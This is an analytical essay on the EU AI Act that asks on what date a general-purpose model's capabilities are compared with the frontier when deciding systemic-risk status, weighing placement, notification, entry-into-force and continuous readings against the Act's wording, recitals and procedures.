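# When "high-impact capabilities" are judged under the EU AI Act: once at market placement, or continuously

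## The definition and the dates at which it could be applied

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Most of the text concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job candidates. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build such applications. *AI Act* (2025), a short guide by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

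The chapter on models has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models have further, heavier duties. Deciding which providers belong in the upper tier requires comparing their models with the best in existence, which change every few months. The Act does not specify the date for this comparison. A model that led the field at its release may be mediocre two years later, and whether its provider still has the heavier duties depends on the date used.

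### General-purpose models and the systemic-risk class

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are typical examples. The definition leaves borderline cases unclear, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP still doesn't qualify if transcription is all it does well.

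The provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, inside an app or through an API (an interface through which other programs call the model). This happens once per model, which makes it an obvious candidate for the date of comparison. It can happen after the public launch, since a company can open a model to American users months before Europeans. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some models that a company runs only internally as placed on the market, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

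The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, considering criteria such as the number of users or the quality of the training data.

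Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative to other models and includes no score or list of dangerous skills. The designation route relies on the same comparison, since "equivalent" there means equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so any uncertainty about what counts as high-impact carries over to the definition of systemic risk.

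Once a model is in the class, *Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires its provider to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

### The compute presumption

Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51(2) uses training compute as a shortcut. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips one week, or about 1,000 chips one year.

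The compute threshold is useful because a company can estimate its training compute before training starts. However, it measures the computation used in training, while the legal test is about capability. *Recital 111* of the Act describes training compute as one relevant approximation according to the state of the art in 2024, and provides for the threshold to change. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as an initial filter. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the capability it was meant to indicate.

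The comparison in Article 3(64) therefore still applies alongside the presumption. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption with a substantiated argument that the model does not belong in the class, for example by showing that it falls short of the most advanced models. A model below the threshold can in principle still have high-impact capabilities. The date used to determine which models are the most advanced matters when a provider contests the presumption or wants an ageing model removed from the class, but not while the provider accepts the presumption.

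That may become more common. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. As more models cross it, it becomes less plausible that all of them are among the most advanced.

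### Two dates in one comparison

Call the capability level of the most advanced general-purpose AI models the frontier. The test in Article 3(64) is then:

**C(M, t1) ≥ F(t2)**

Here M is the model under assessment, C(M, t1) is its capability on date t1, and F(t2) is the frontier on date t2. The sign ≥ stands for "match or exceed". M has high-impact capabilities if the inequality holds and lacks them otherwise, even if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, since models lead on some tests and trail on others, but the problem with the dates would be the same with several numbers.

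The dates t1 and t2 can differ because the two sides of the inequality change for different reasons. F rises when any company releases a better model than the existing ones, while C(M, ·) changes only when someone changes M.

Providers change their models substantially after release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The Commission's guidelines treat all such later work by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after market placement. An update therefore seems not to create a new model with a new placement date. M keeps its original date, though it may be considerably more capable than it was then.

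The date of the version under assessment is t1, even if somebody tests that version much later. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. If a researcher finds, six months after release, that an unmodified model could always do something nobody had thought to try, the finding is evidence about C on the day of release, and t1 stays the same.

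### Four readings and an invented example

In this section, p is the day the provider places M on the market, n is the day it notifies the Commission of M, and t is any day from p onwards. These dates allow four readings of the definition, plus a mixed case.

| Reading | t1 (the model) | t2 (the frontier) |
|---|---|---|
| Placement reading | p | p |
| Continuous reading | every t | the same t |
| Notification reading | n, or a forecast of the finished model | n |
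| Entry-into-force reading | p, or any later t | 1 August 2024 |
| Mixed case | every t | p |

The placement reading requires one comparison, and its result lasts. The continuous reading requires a new comparison at every moment, so a model's status can change even if nobody modifies the model. The notification reading uses the moment the Commission's guidelines refer to. This is awkward because a provider may have to notify before training is complete, so the capability being compared can be a predicted one, in which case t1 is later than t2. The entry-into-force reading fixes the frontier permanently at its 2024 level.

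The mixed case is a variant of the placement reading. The frontier stays where it was on the day of placement (t2 is fixed), but the model is assessed again as it improves (t1 moves). Someone might well prefer this reading if they think providers should know in advance what level of capability their models will be judged against, but should not escape the class by releasing a weak version first and strengthening it later.

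Suppose capability is a score on a single test, and model A scores 70 on the day its provider places it on the market, when the frontier is 68. Eighteen months later, A is unchanged and the frontier is 90. For the other readings, suppose also that the frontier was 50 on 1 August 2024, and 65 when A's provider notified the Commission and correctly forecast a score of 70.

Model B has the same notification and placement dates. It scores 60 at release, as its provider forecast, and an update raises its score to 75 by the end of the eighteen months.

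| Reading | A at release | A after 18 months | B at release | B after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | in (70 ≥ 68) | in | out (60 < 68) | out |
| Continuous | in (70 ≥ 68) | out (70 < 90) | out (60 < 68) | out (75 < 90) |
| Notification | in (70 ≥ 65) | in | out (60 < 65) | out |
| Entry-into-force | in (70 ≥ 50) | in | in (60 ≥ 50) | in |
| Mixed case | in (70 ≥ 68) | in | out (60 < 68) | in (75 ≥ 68) |

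(The 68 leaves A itself out of the frontier. Count A in and the frontier is 70 that day, which A matches, so the answer is the same.)

All the readings put A in the class on the day of release, but they differ afterwards. If M does not change and the frontier only rises, repeated comparison can remove M from the class but never add it, so continuous assessment is less demanding here than it sounds. For an unimproved model, the dispute between the placement and continuous readings is about whether, and when, its provider may stop performing the extra duties.

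Applied literally, the continuous reading may also keep A in the class only briefly. If the frontier climbs evenly from 68 to 90 over the eighteen months, it passes 70 after about seven weeks, and A would then drop out. Anyone who favours that reading probably has to count a model slightly behind the leader as a "match", and then say how far behind it can be.

The remaining options give different results for Model B. Under the entry-into-force reading, B has high-impact capabilities from the start, even though it was never near the frontier of its day. The same would be true of almost any serious model of later years. The update changes B's classification only in the mixed case. Under the continuous reading, B falls further behind the frontier despite improving by 15 points, because the frontier gained 22 in the same period.

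More generally, a later t2 means a higher bar whenever the frontier is rising. For an unchanged model that reaches the market after its notification, the entry-into-force reading is the easiest test to meet, followed by notification, placement and then continuous comparison. A model scoring 66 would be in the class on the notification reading but not on the placement reading. For older models, the notification bar can be higher than the placement bar, because notification can come long after release. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

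### No ruling so far

The Commission alone enforces this chapter of the Act, but its guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. As of late November 2026, no EU court had ruled on Article 3(64) or Article 51, including on which date counts. There has been little time for a dispute to arise, because the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of enforcement only in mid-October.

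The AI Act cases that have reached the Court concern other matters. The Sofia District Court referred the three described here. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, is about automated telephone bills and a consumer's right to an explanation under Article 86. The Court found a second reference between the same parties manifestly inadmissible in December 2025, according to *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), in the same journal. In the third, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists as pending, the Sofia court asks, among other things, whether software that helped a court's expert write a report is a high-risk AI system.

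EU Law Radar's commentary on that last case shows how the usual methods of interpretation can lead to different results. The relevant entry in the Act covers AI intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf. An expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the entry does not cover the software. The recital behind the entry gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for regulating such tools, and those risks are the same whoever runs the software, so a reading based on the entry's purpose could include it.

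EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law it belongs to. Where the wording leaves a question open, judges look to the neighbouring articles, the recitals and the law's aims.

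## What the wording says about time

The English definition of high-impact capabilities contains no date and no adverb such as "currently" or "originally". Any guidance on timing has to come from the words "match or exceed", "recorded" and "the most advanced" in the definition, or from the present tense of Article 51, which applies it.

### "Match or exceed"

The comparison set is the group of models whose capabilities make up the frontier. A model that is on the market and strong enough belongs to that group, so it can match the group's best capabilities but cannot exceed them. The words "or exceed" would then have no effect.

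The placement reading avoids this problem, and the word "exceed" is its best support in the definition. On release day M has no track record, so the frontier consists entirely of other models, and M can be stronger than, equal to or weaker than them. The wording "match or exceed" therefore seems designed for a newly released model.

This argument is weak, though. A proponent of the continuous reading can leave M out of its own comparison set on every date, so that a leading model exceeds the others until a rival overtakes it. The definition contains no such exception, but it would be a natural one. The definition also uses the plural "models", and in a set of five models of unequal strength, the best exceeds the other four. Finally, M is just as much a newcomer on the day its provider notifies the Commission, so the word "exceed" can't settle whether capabilities are judged at placement or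 at notification.

### "Recorded"

The drafters could have written "the capabilities of the most advanced models", but they added the word "recorded", which has two plausible meanings. It may mean observed and documented, in which case the frontier is the documented capabilities of the models leading at the time. Or it may refer to a record in the sporting sense, which stands until another model beats it, even if the model that set it is no longer available.

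These meanings give different answers when a leading model is withdrawn. Suppose the best model scores 90, its provider withdraws it, and the best remaining model scores 80. Another company then releases a model that scores 85. The new model exceeds the frontier if only the documented capabilities of available models count. If the highest score ever reached counts instead, the new model falls short, and the strongest available model is outside the class. The meanings give the same answer as long as the leading models stay available and the frontier rises.

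Reading the definition as a high-water mark doesn't settle the date either, because a high-water mark is the highest level reached up to some day, and the definition leaves that day open.

A defender of the entry-into-force reading would rely on the grammar. "Recorded" is a past participle, so perhaps it refers to capabilities that people had already recorded when the Act became law. But a past participle takes its time from the context. If a race organiser offers a prize to anyone who beats the fastest time recorded on the course, a runner has to beat the fastest time before their own run. The fastest time on the day the organiser printed the rules is irrelevant. (The example resembles the placement reading because a run is a single event. Whether classification is also a single event is the point in dispute.)

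The best argument for the notification reading also rests on the word "recorded". A provider first has to deal with the class when it must notify, and whoever prepares the notification can use only capabilities recorded by then. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page from early 2025, explains that the provider must notify within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that the model will meet it. But anyone who makes the comparison later is also limited to the capabilities recorded by that date, and neither Article 3(64) nor Article 51 mentions notification.

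The word "recorded" causes trouble for the placement reading in particular because it modifies only the frontier side of the comparison. M's actual capabilities count, whether or not anyone has found them yet, while the frontier consists of known capabilities. In the inequality C(M, t1) ≥ F(t2), F is what people had found out about the leading models by t2, so it can rise without any new release as testers learn more about existing models.

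Suppose M scores 70 on its release day, when the best other model has a recorded score of 68. Three months later, a tester finds a better way to prompt that other model, and it scores 74. The model hasn't changed, so it could have scored 74 on M's release day. M therefore matched the frontier that day according to the record as it then stood, but not according to the corrected record. Anyone who adopts the placement reading has to choose between the two. The word "recorded" favours the record as it stood, which also spares the provider a surprise.

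### The French, German and Spanish versions

English has no priority in EU law. In *CILFIT* (Case 283/81, 1982), the Court of Justice held that all language versions of a Community law are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. When versions diverge, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it explained in *Bouchereau* (Case 30/77, 1977). The Act's latest amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in 24 languages, so a provider whose argument relied on one English word would have to account for the other 23 versions.

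The table's French and Spanish wording comes from the Official Journal of the European Union, which published the Spanish text on 12 July 2024 (European Union, 2024). *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), a commentary for the media authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, reproduces the German wording.

| Version | "match or exceed" | "recorded in" | Literal sense of the second expression |
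|---|---|---|---|
| French | *égales ou supérieures aux* | *enregistrées dans* | recorded or registered in |
| German | *entsprechen oder … übersteigen* | *bei … festgestellten* | found or established in |
| Spanish | *igualan o superan* | *mostradas por* | shown by |

None of these versions contains a date. All of them use a past participle where English has "recorded", so the argument about grammar can be made in each language and fails for the same reason.

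The wording gives less support to the high-water mark reading. In English, "recorded" suggests a sporting record because the two words look alike. But the French word for a sporting record is *un record*, while *enregistrées* is what a weather service writes about the temperatures it has measured. The German *festgestellt* describes a finding, and the Spanish *mostradas* a display. A finding about a model remains a finding after the model is withdrawn, but the participle doesn't determine in any of the four languages whether a withdrawn model still counts among "the most advanced models".

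The language versions differ on how a capability enters the comparison. The German requires that somebody has established it, while the Spanish requires only that the model has shown it. A capability that a company demonstrates to a few visitors, without publishing anything, fits *mostradas* fairly well and the English "recorded" rather badly. This difference could matter for models that few outsiders have tested, but it has no bearing on the date.

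Recital 111, which restates the definition, gives another reason not to lean too heavily on "recorded". The English recital repeats the word and the Spanish one repeats *mostradas por*, but the French one has no participle and refers simply to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Although a recital can't override an article, the French omission would be hard to explain if "recorded" had been meant to fix the frontier at a particular moment or to keep withdrawn models in the comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also paraphrases the definition without the participle.

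The continuous reading works only if a model can "match" the leading model while scoring slightly below it. The French text leaves little room for this because *égales* means equal. The German *entsprechen* means to correspond, which leaves more room, since a model that scores 70 arguably corresponds to a leader at 72. A proponent of the continuous reading could therefore cite the German text, though an opponent would probably answer with the French.

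### "The most advanced"

A superlative without a date refers to different things at different times. "The tallest building in Europe" referred to a different building in 1990 than it does now. Someone who uses the phrase normally means the tallest at the time of speaking, and someone who applies a rule containing it normally means the tallest at the time of applying the rule. The continuous reading is strongest here, because it would be strange to say that a model matches the most advanced models when a dozen newer ones far surpass it.

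The European Commission reads the phrase in much the same way on its question-and-answer page. It describes a systemic-risk model as one of the most advanced "at that point in time", and adds that membership of the class may change over time as the state of the art develops and society adapts to more capable models. The remark about adaptation is more telling, because adaptation would be a reason for models to leave the class. New releases could change the membership even under the placement reading, since each one could join.

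The same page describes the frontier as the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models "so far". That sounds like the highest level ever reached, even by models since withdrawn, though the Commission's staff probably didn't have those models in mind. Neither "at that point in time" nor "so far" appears in Article 3(64), and a question-and-answer page can't amend a regulation.

The superlative in "the most advanced models" ties the frontier to the moment when somebody applies the rule, but it doesn't settle how often the rule must be applied. If the Act calls for a single comparison on the day of placement, the phrase refers to the models of that day, so the wording also fits the placement reading. The superlative does count against the entry-into-force reading, under which the phrase would always mean the models of summer 2024. *CILFIT* slightly supports that objection, since the Court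 held that interpreters should consider how EU law has developed by the date on which a provision applies. But the Court was referring to the development of the law, and it is doubtful that the remark extends to technology.

### The present tense in Article 51

Under Article 51(1)(a), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if "it has high impact capabilities", as evaluated with suitable tools and methods. A supporter of continuous comparison will point to the present tense of "has". The article doesn't tie the condition to the time when the provider placed the model on the market, so a model that no longer has high-impact capabilities no longer meets it.

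However, legislators write nearly all conditions in the present tense, including those that are checked only once. For example, the compute presumption in Article 51(2) applies when a model's training compute "is greater than" 10^25 FLOP, even though the training run is over and the total won't change unless the model is modified. The present-tense "has" in Article 51(1) therefore doesn't by itself require repeated testing.

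Even if one takes the tense of "has" seriously, it bears mainly on M. It suggests that the capabilities in question are those M has now, which moves t1 to the present, but it doesn't indicate whether t2 moves too. "Has" therefore supports the mixed case, in which M improves while the frontier stays at its placement-day level, about as well as it supports the continuous reading. In the earlier example, Model B rose from 60 to 75 after an update, against a placement-day frontier of 68, so it is grammatical and true to say that B now has capabilities that match or exceed that frontier.

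The present tense of "has" is more of a problem for the notification reading, because a half-trained model doesn't yet have the capabilities its developers expect. On that reading, "has" must mean "will have, according to a forecast". The notification rules allow for forecasts of compute, but capabilities are harder to predict.

### The argument from silence

In Recital 111, the sentence after the definition mentions a model's "placing on the market". The next sentence ties the usefulness of training compute as a measure to a date, "the time of entry into force of this Regulation". The French and Spanish versions also refer to entry into force in equivalent terms.

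The definition gives no date, although the drafters referred to the Act's entry into force two sentences later. If they had wanted to measure every future model against the frontier of 2024, they could have used the same reference in the definition. They presumably didn't want that, though this is an argument from silence.

This is a fairly good argument against the entry-into-force reading, but it isn't conclusive, because the two sentences serve different purposes. The dated sentence describes compute as a useful proxy for now that may become a poor one, and the drafters had an obvious reason to date a scientific claim that might stop being true. The definition makes no scientific claim, and its lack of a date could be deliberate or could mean that nobody thought of the question. However, the recital also describes the compute threshold as "initial" and calls for it to change over time,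 and Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change it. It would be odd to fix the frontier permanently in 2024 while expecting the threshold to change.

The definition's silence about time gives almost no support to any of the other readings, because every reading adds words to the definition. The drafters could have written "placing on the market", a defined term of the Act that appears in the sentence between the definition and the date. If the silence is evidence that they didn't mean the time of entry into force, it is equally evidence that they didn't mean the time of placement. They could also have written "at any time" or "at the time of notification", and EU legislators have named reference dates in other laws.

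The continuous reading may add the least to the text. A condition without a time limit ordinarily has to hold whenever the rule applies, so an interpreter might take the lack of a date to mean that the timing is unrestricted. But someone still has to determine whether Article 51 applies to a model once, when it enters the class, or throughout its life. The definition doesn't settle this, but the procedure in the neighbouring articles may.

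### How many models count as "the most advanced"

The date alone doesn't determine which models are at the frontier. The phrase "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" is plural but gives no number, so it could mean the top two or the top twenty.

It is also unclear how to turn several models into one standard. Suppose one leading model scores 90 on programming and 70 on biology, and another scores 75 and 88. If a model has to match the best recorded score in each field, the standard is 90 and 88, and neither leader meets it. It could then happen that no model qualifies, which can't be right. It makes more sense to require that a model match at least one of the most advanced models overall. But then the weakest model in that group determines the threshold, so which models qualify depends on how large the group is.

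The size of the set also affects how much the date matters. In the earlier example, Model A scored 70 and dropped out under the continuous reading after about seven weeks, when the leader passed it. If the set instead includes every model within 15 points of the leader, Model A stays in it until the leader passes 85, which takes about fourteen months at the same rate of progress. With a large enough set, the continuous and placement readings agree for most of a model's commercial life.

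In early 2025, the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models, which gives a rough indication of the size of the set of most advanced models. An update doesn't seem to create a new model, so a company that updates its flagship every month doesn't add a member to the set each time. The compute threshold can't define the set. If every model above 10^25 FLOP counted as one of the most advanced, each would match at least one member of the set, itself, and no provider could rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weak.

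### Models sold elsewhere, and models nobody can buy

The Act imposes duties on providers that place models on the EU market, but it can measure those models against one that is on sale only in the United States or China. Similarly, a city could cap its taxi fares at the lowest fare in any neighbouring city without regulating taxis there.

The text mostly supports including models that have not been released in the EU. Article 3(64) refers to general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63), as the European Commission reproduces it, defines by what they can do. The definition includes the phrase "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which is there to make the method of release irrelevant. Since placing on the market means the EU market, one could argue that the definition presupposes a European release, but the phrase would be a roundabout way to introduce a geographical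 limit. Leaving foreign models out would also mean, oddly, that a company that delayed its best model's European launch would lower the frontier for everyone else in Europe.

It is harder to decide whether unreleased models belong to the comparison set. By late 2026 the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. If those models are included, the frontier is above any model on sale.

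Article 3(63) seems to rule out models that are not yet on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 3(64) uses that defined term, so an excluded model can't be among the most advanced general-purpose AI models it refers to. Two provisions on the Act's scope support this reading. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

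The exclusion probably doesn't cover every unreleased model, though. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, some duties, including the duty to notify, apply during development. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks from developing systemic-risk models. Both rules imply that a model can be a general-purpose AI model, and even one with systemic risk, before its release.

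It is also unclear whether the exclusion in Article 3(63) covers a model that a company uses every day for ordinary business. A laboratory that has its strongest model run experiments is doing research, but if the same model answers the finance department's questions, "research, development or prototyping" no longer describes its use very well. The exclusion also applies only to use before a model is placed on the market. On a strictly literal reading, it would therefore cover a model awaiting release but not one that the company never intends to sell, which is probably not what anybody intended.

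Internal use can amount to placement if the provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The European Commission, citing recital 97, explains that the exemption for inessential internal uses that don't affect people's rights is not available for systemic-risk models. An internal model that outperforms every released model would have high-impact capabilities even if the frontier included only released models, so its provider couldn't use the exemption. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes a provider's own use of it "in the Union". Whether internal use counts as placement may therefore depend on whether the provider's staff in Dublin or Paris have access, or only those in California.

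The word "recorded" excludes some of the remaining cases. Test results that a company keeps to itself are hardly a record, since competitors can't measure their models against them. But laboratories do publish results from models they haven't released, and those results are recorded in the ordinary sense. The research exclusion is the only part of the text that could rule them out.

If that barrier fails, the readings that use a recent frontier have a problem. Suppose the best models on sale score 90 and the best internal ones score 100. A new public model that scores 90 then falls short of the frontier on the day of its release, under both the placement and continuous readings. Unless "match" allows a ten-point gap, the class would contain no model on sale.

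## What the surrounding articles say about time

The articles around the definition set deadlines and procedures and impose duties that can last for years. None specifies when a model should be compared with the frontier, but several rest on assumptions about when a model can enter or leave the class of systemic-risk models.

Legislators could have settled the date when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of "safety component" because providers couldn't tell from the old wording whether their systems qualified, but it seems to have left the rules on systemic-risk models alone. The European Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and it marks none in Articles 51 and 52. Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance assessments, describes Annex XIII as unchanged since its adoption in its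 page *Annex XIII*, and reports the same of Article 55. Its *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* has no entry about how models enter the class. This inaction is weak evidence that legislators approved of the Commission's guidelines, which were a year old by then, because the amendment dealt mostly with AI systems and no court case had drawn attention to the missing date.

### Article 51(3) and the state of the art

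Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in Article 51 when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a legal act that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law.

The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold by delegated act is consistent with two readings of the definition. Perhaps the meaning of "high-impact capabilities" changes as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission has to adjust the threshold because it doesn't update automatically. Or perhaps the definition is fixed and legislators left all changes to delegated acts, so that providers learn of a change from the Official Journal and not from a competitor's product launch.

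The Commission can amend the thresholds by delegated act but not the definition in Article 3(64), which is a problem for the second picture. Suppose the definition refers permanently to the frontier of 2024, and the Commission raises the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep up with newer models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But if it matched the best models of 2024, it would still have them, and its provider would still have the extra duties. The delegated act would change who has to prove what without changing which models belong in the class.

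Article 51(3) also gives two examples of developments that might call for an amendment: "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". If the target is a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because reaching that level then takes fewer operations. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change how many operations a given capability takes. It is therefore a reason to change a threshold measured in operations only if the target is the current frontier rather than the frontier of 2024. The current frontier rises as companies spend the savings on larger training runs.

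*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A threshold tied to the largest training runs would have to rise tenfold about every year and a half to keep up with that growth, whereas one tied to a fixed capability would have to fall.

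The hardware example therefore counts against the entry-into-force reading if the drafters chose it with care, which they may not have. Recital 111 contains the same pair of examples, but the repetition could reflect either careful thought or copying.

Article 51(3) is less helpful for choosing between the placement and continuous readings. It does not limit new thresholds to later models, and Erben and colleagues assume that no such limit exists. They warn that lowering the threshold could bring in older models unless the Commission added a further condition, such as one about the date of development. A supporter of the placement reading can argue instead that each new threshold applies only to later models, so a model released in 2025 keeps the 2025 threshold. If Erben and colleagues are right, a delegated act can create or remove the presumption for an unchanged model years after its release.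 That is hard to reconcile with the view that placement settles a model's status for good, although the status would change only with occasional delegated acts, not whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### Notification before training ends

A provider's two weeks for notifying the Commission can begin before its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the period also starts when "it becomes known that" the condition "will be met". In practice, the trigger is the compute threshold. In ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, the legislators explain that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines therefore ask providers to estimate total compute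 before they start the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general capabilities. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before it places the model on the market.

The gap between notification and release can be long. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will pass the threshold, and they put the length of a training run at two to six months. A provider that knows three weeks ahead has to notify at least one week before training starts. In the invented example from the beginning, the frontier rose by 22 points in eighteen months, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, it would rise by about 3 to 8 points between notification and release, even if the provider released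 the model on the day training ended.

This timetable is hard to reconcile with a test applied only at market placement, because under such a test a model could not meet the condition before its release. But a model passes 10^25 operations during training, perhaps months before anyone outside the company can use it. According to the guidelines, the model belongs to the class as soon as it meets the condition, and its provider's duties begin then.

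Supporters of the placement reading can answer that the words "will be met" may only require advance notice of a classification that takes effect on release, much as an airline files a flight plan before the flight begins. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives this view some support. It describes the Act as regulating only models that providers place on the EU market, and it cites the exclusion for models used in research and development before then. On that view, an unfinished model can't be a systemic-risk model yet, so the notification is a forecast.

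The flight-plan answer doesn't cover models that cross the threshold after release. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle and give notice if the total passes the threshold. This model can therefore enter the class long after placement, whereas a test applied only at placement would permanently exclude it.

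Recital 111 counts only the computation used to enhance a model "prior to deployment". The guidelines' approach seems more natural, because the improved version has its own deployment and the extra training took place before it. Those who favour a single assessment at market placement could instead argue that the total is final on the day the original model is released.

Article 52(1) is thus fairly good evidence that t1, the date used for the model's own capability, can fall before or after placement. It is poor evidence about t2, the date used for the frontier, because the compute threshold is a fixed number and whether a model passes it does not depend on other models. So the article fits the mixed case, where only t1 moves, about as well as it fits the continuous reading.

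The notification reading makes a model's classification depend on when its provider notifies the Commission. Suppose a model scores 66, and the frontier is 65 when notification is due and 68 at release. If the provider notifies on time, the model is in the class. If the provider breaks the rule and waits until release, the model is out, so the provider gains from its own delay. A provider that never notifies has no notification date, yet Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate its model, and the guidelines date the provider's duties from the moment the model met the condition. Notification therefore seems to report that a model belongs to the class rather than place it there. The Commission does judge rebuttals by the state of the field at the time of notification, but that may be only a practical choice about evidence.

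### A presumption that does not fade

A provider might train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and release it when it is among the best in the world. The provider wouldn't contest the model's status, because it would lose. Two years later, a dozen rivals could be far ahead, but the model's training compute would still be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would still apply unless the Commission had changed the threshold.

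Article 51(2) doesn't refer to other models, so the presumption doesn't weaken as more capable models are released. It ends if the Commission raises the threshold above the model's total training compute, and it is rebutted if the Commission accepts that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 partly because the current one captures models of earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. That advice would make little sense if the presumption stopped applying to older models automatically.

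Article 52(2) allows the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", which for this model was due two years ago, and the Act provides no later occasion for a provider in this position. If the continuous reading is correct, the model may no longer have high-impact capabilities, but the provider still has to overcome a presumption, and the Act states no procedure for doing so. A provider that decides on its own that its model no longer belongs to the class, and stops evaluating it, takes a considerable risk.

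Having only one opportunity to rebut is useful evidence for the placement and notification readings, because it suggests only one comparison. The rest of Article 52(2) also supports these readings, because it requires the provider to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Nearly every model falls behind its rivals, so falling behind is not exceptional. It also depends mainly on the rivals and is only loosely a characteristic of the model.

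A defender of continuous comparison would say that Article 52(2) governs one stage of a procedure, at which a successful rebuttal would be exceptional because most models above the threshold are new and close to the frontier. The article doesn't limit a provider to presenting arguments with its notification. And a presumption is a rule about what the Commission should assume until someone shows otherwise. If nobody could reopen the question after the facts had changed, training compute would count for more than the capability it is supposed to indicate. A provider could presumably write to the Commission at any time, though the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

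This defence is reasonable. Procedural rules often fail to provide for a situation that the substantive rule allows, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the situation can't arise. Still, if legislators had expected models to leave the class routinely, they would probably have included a procedure for providers to raise the matter.

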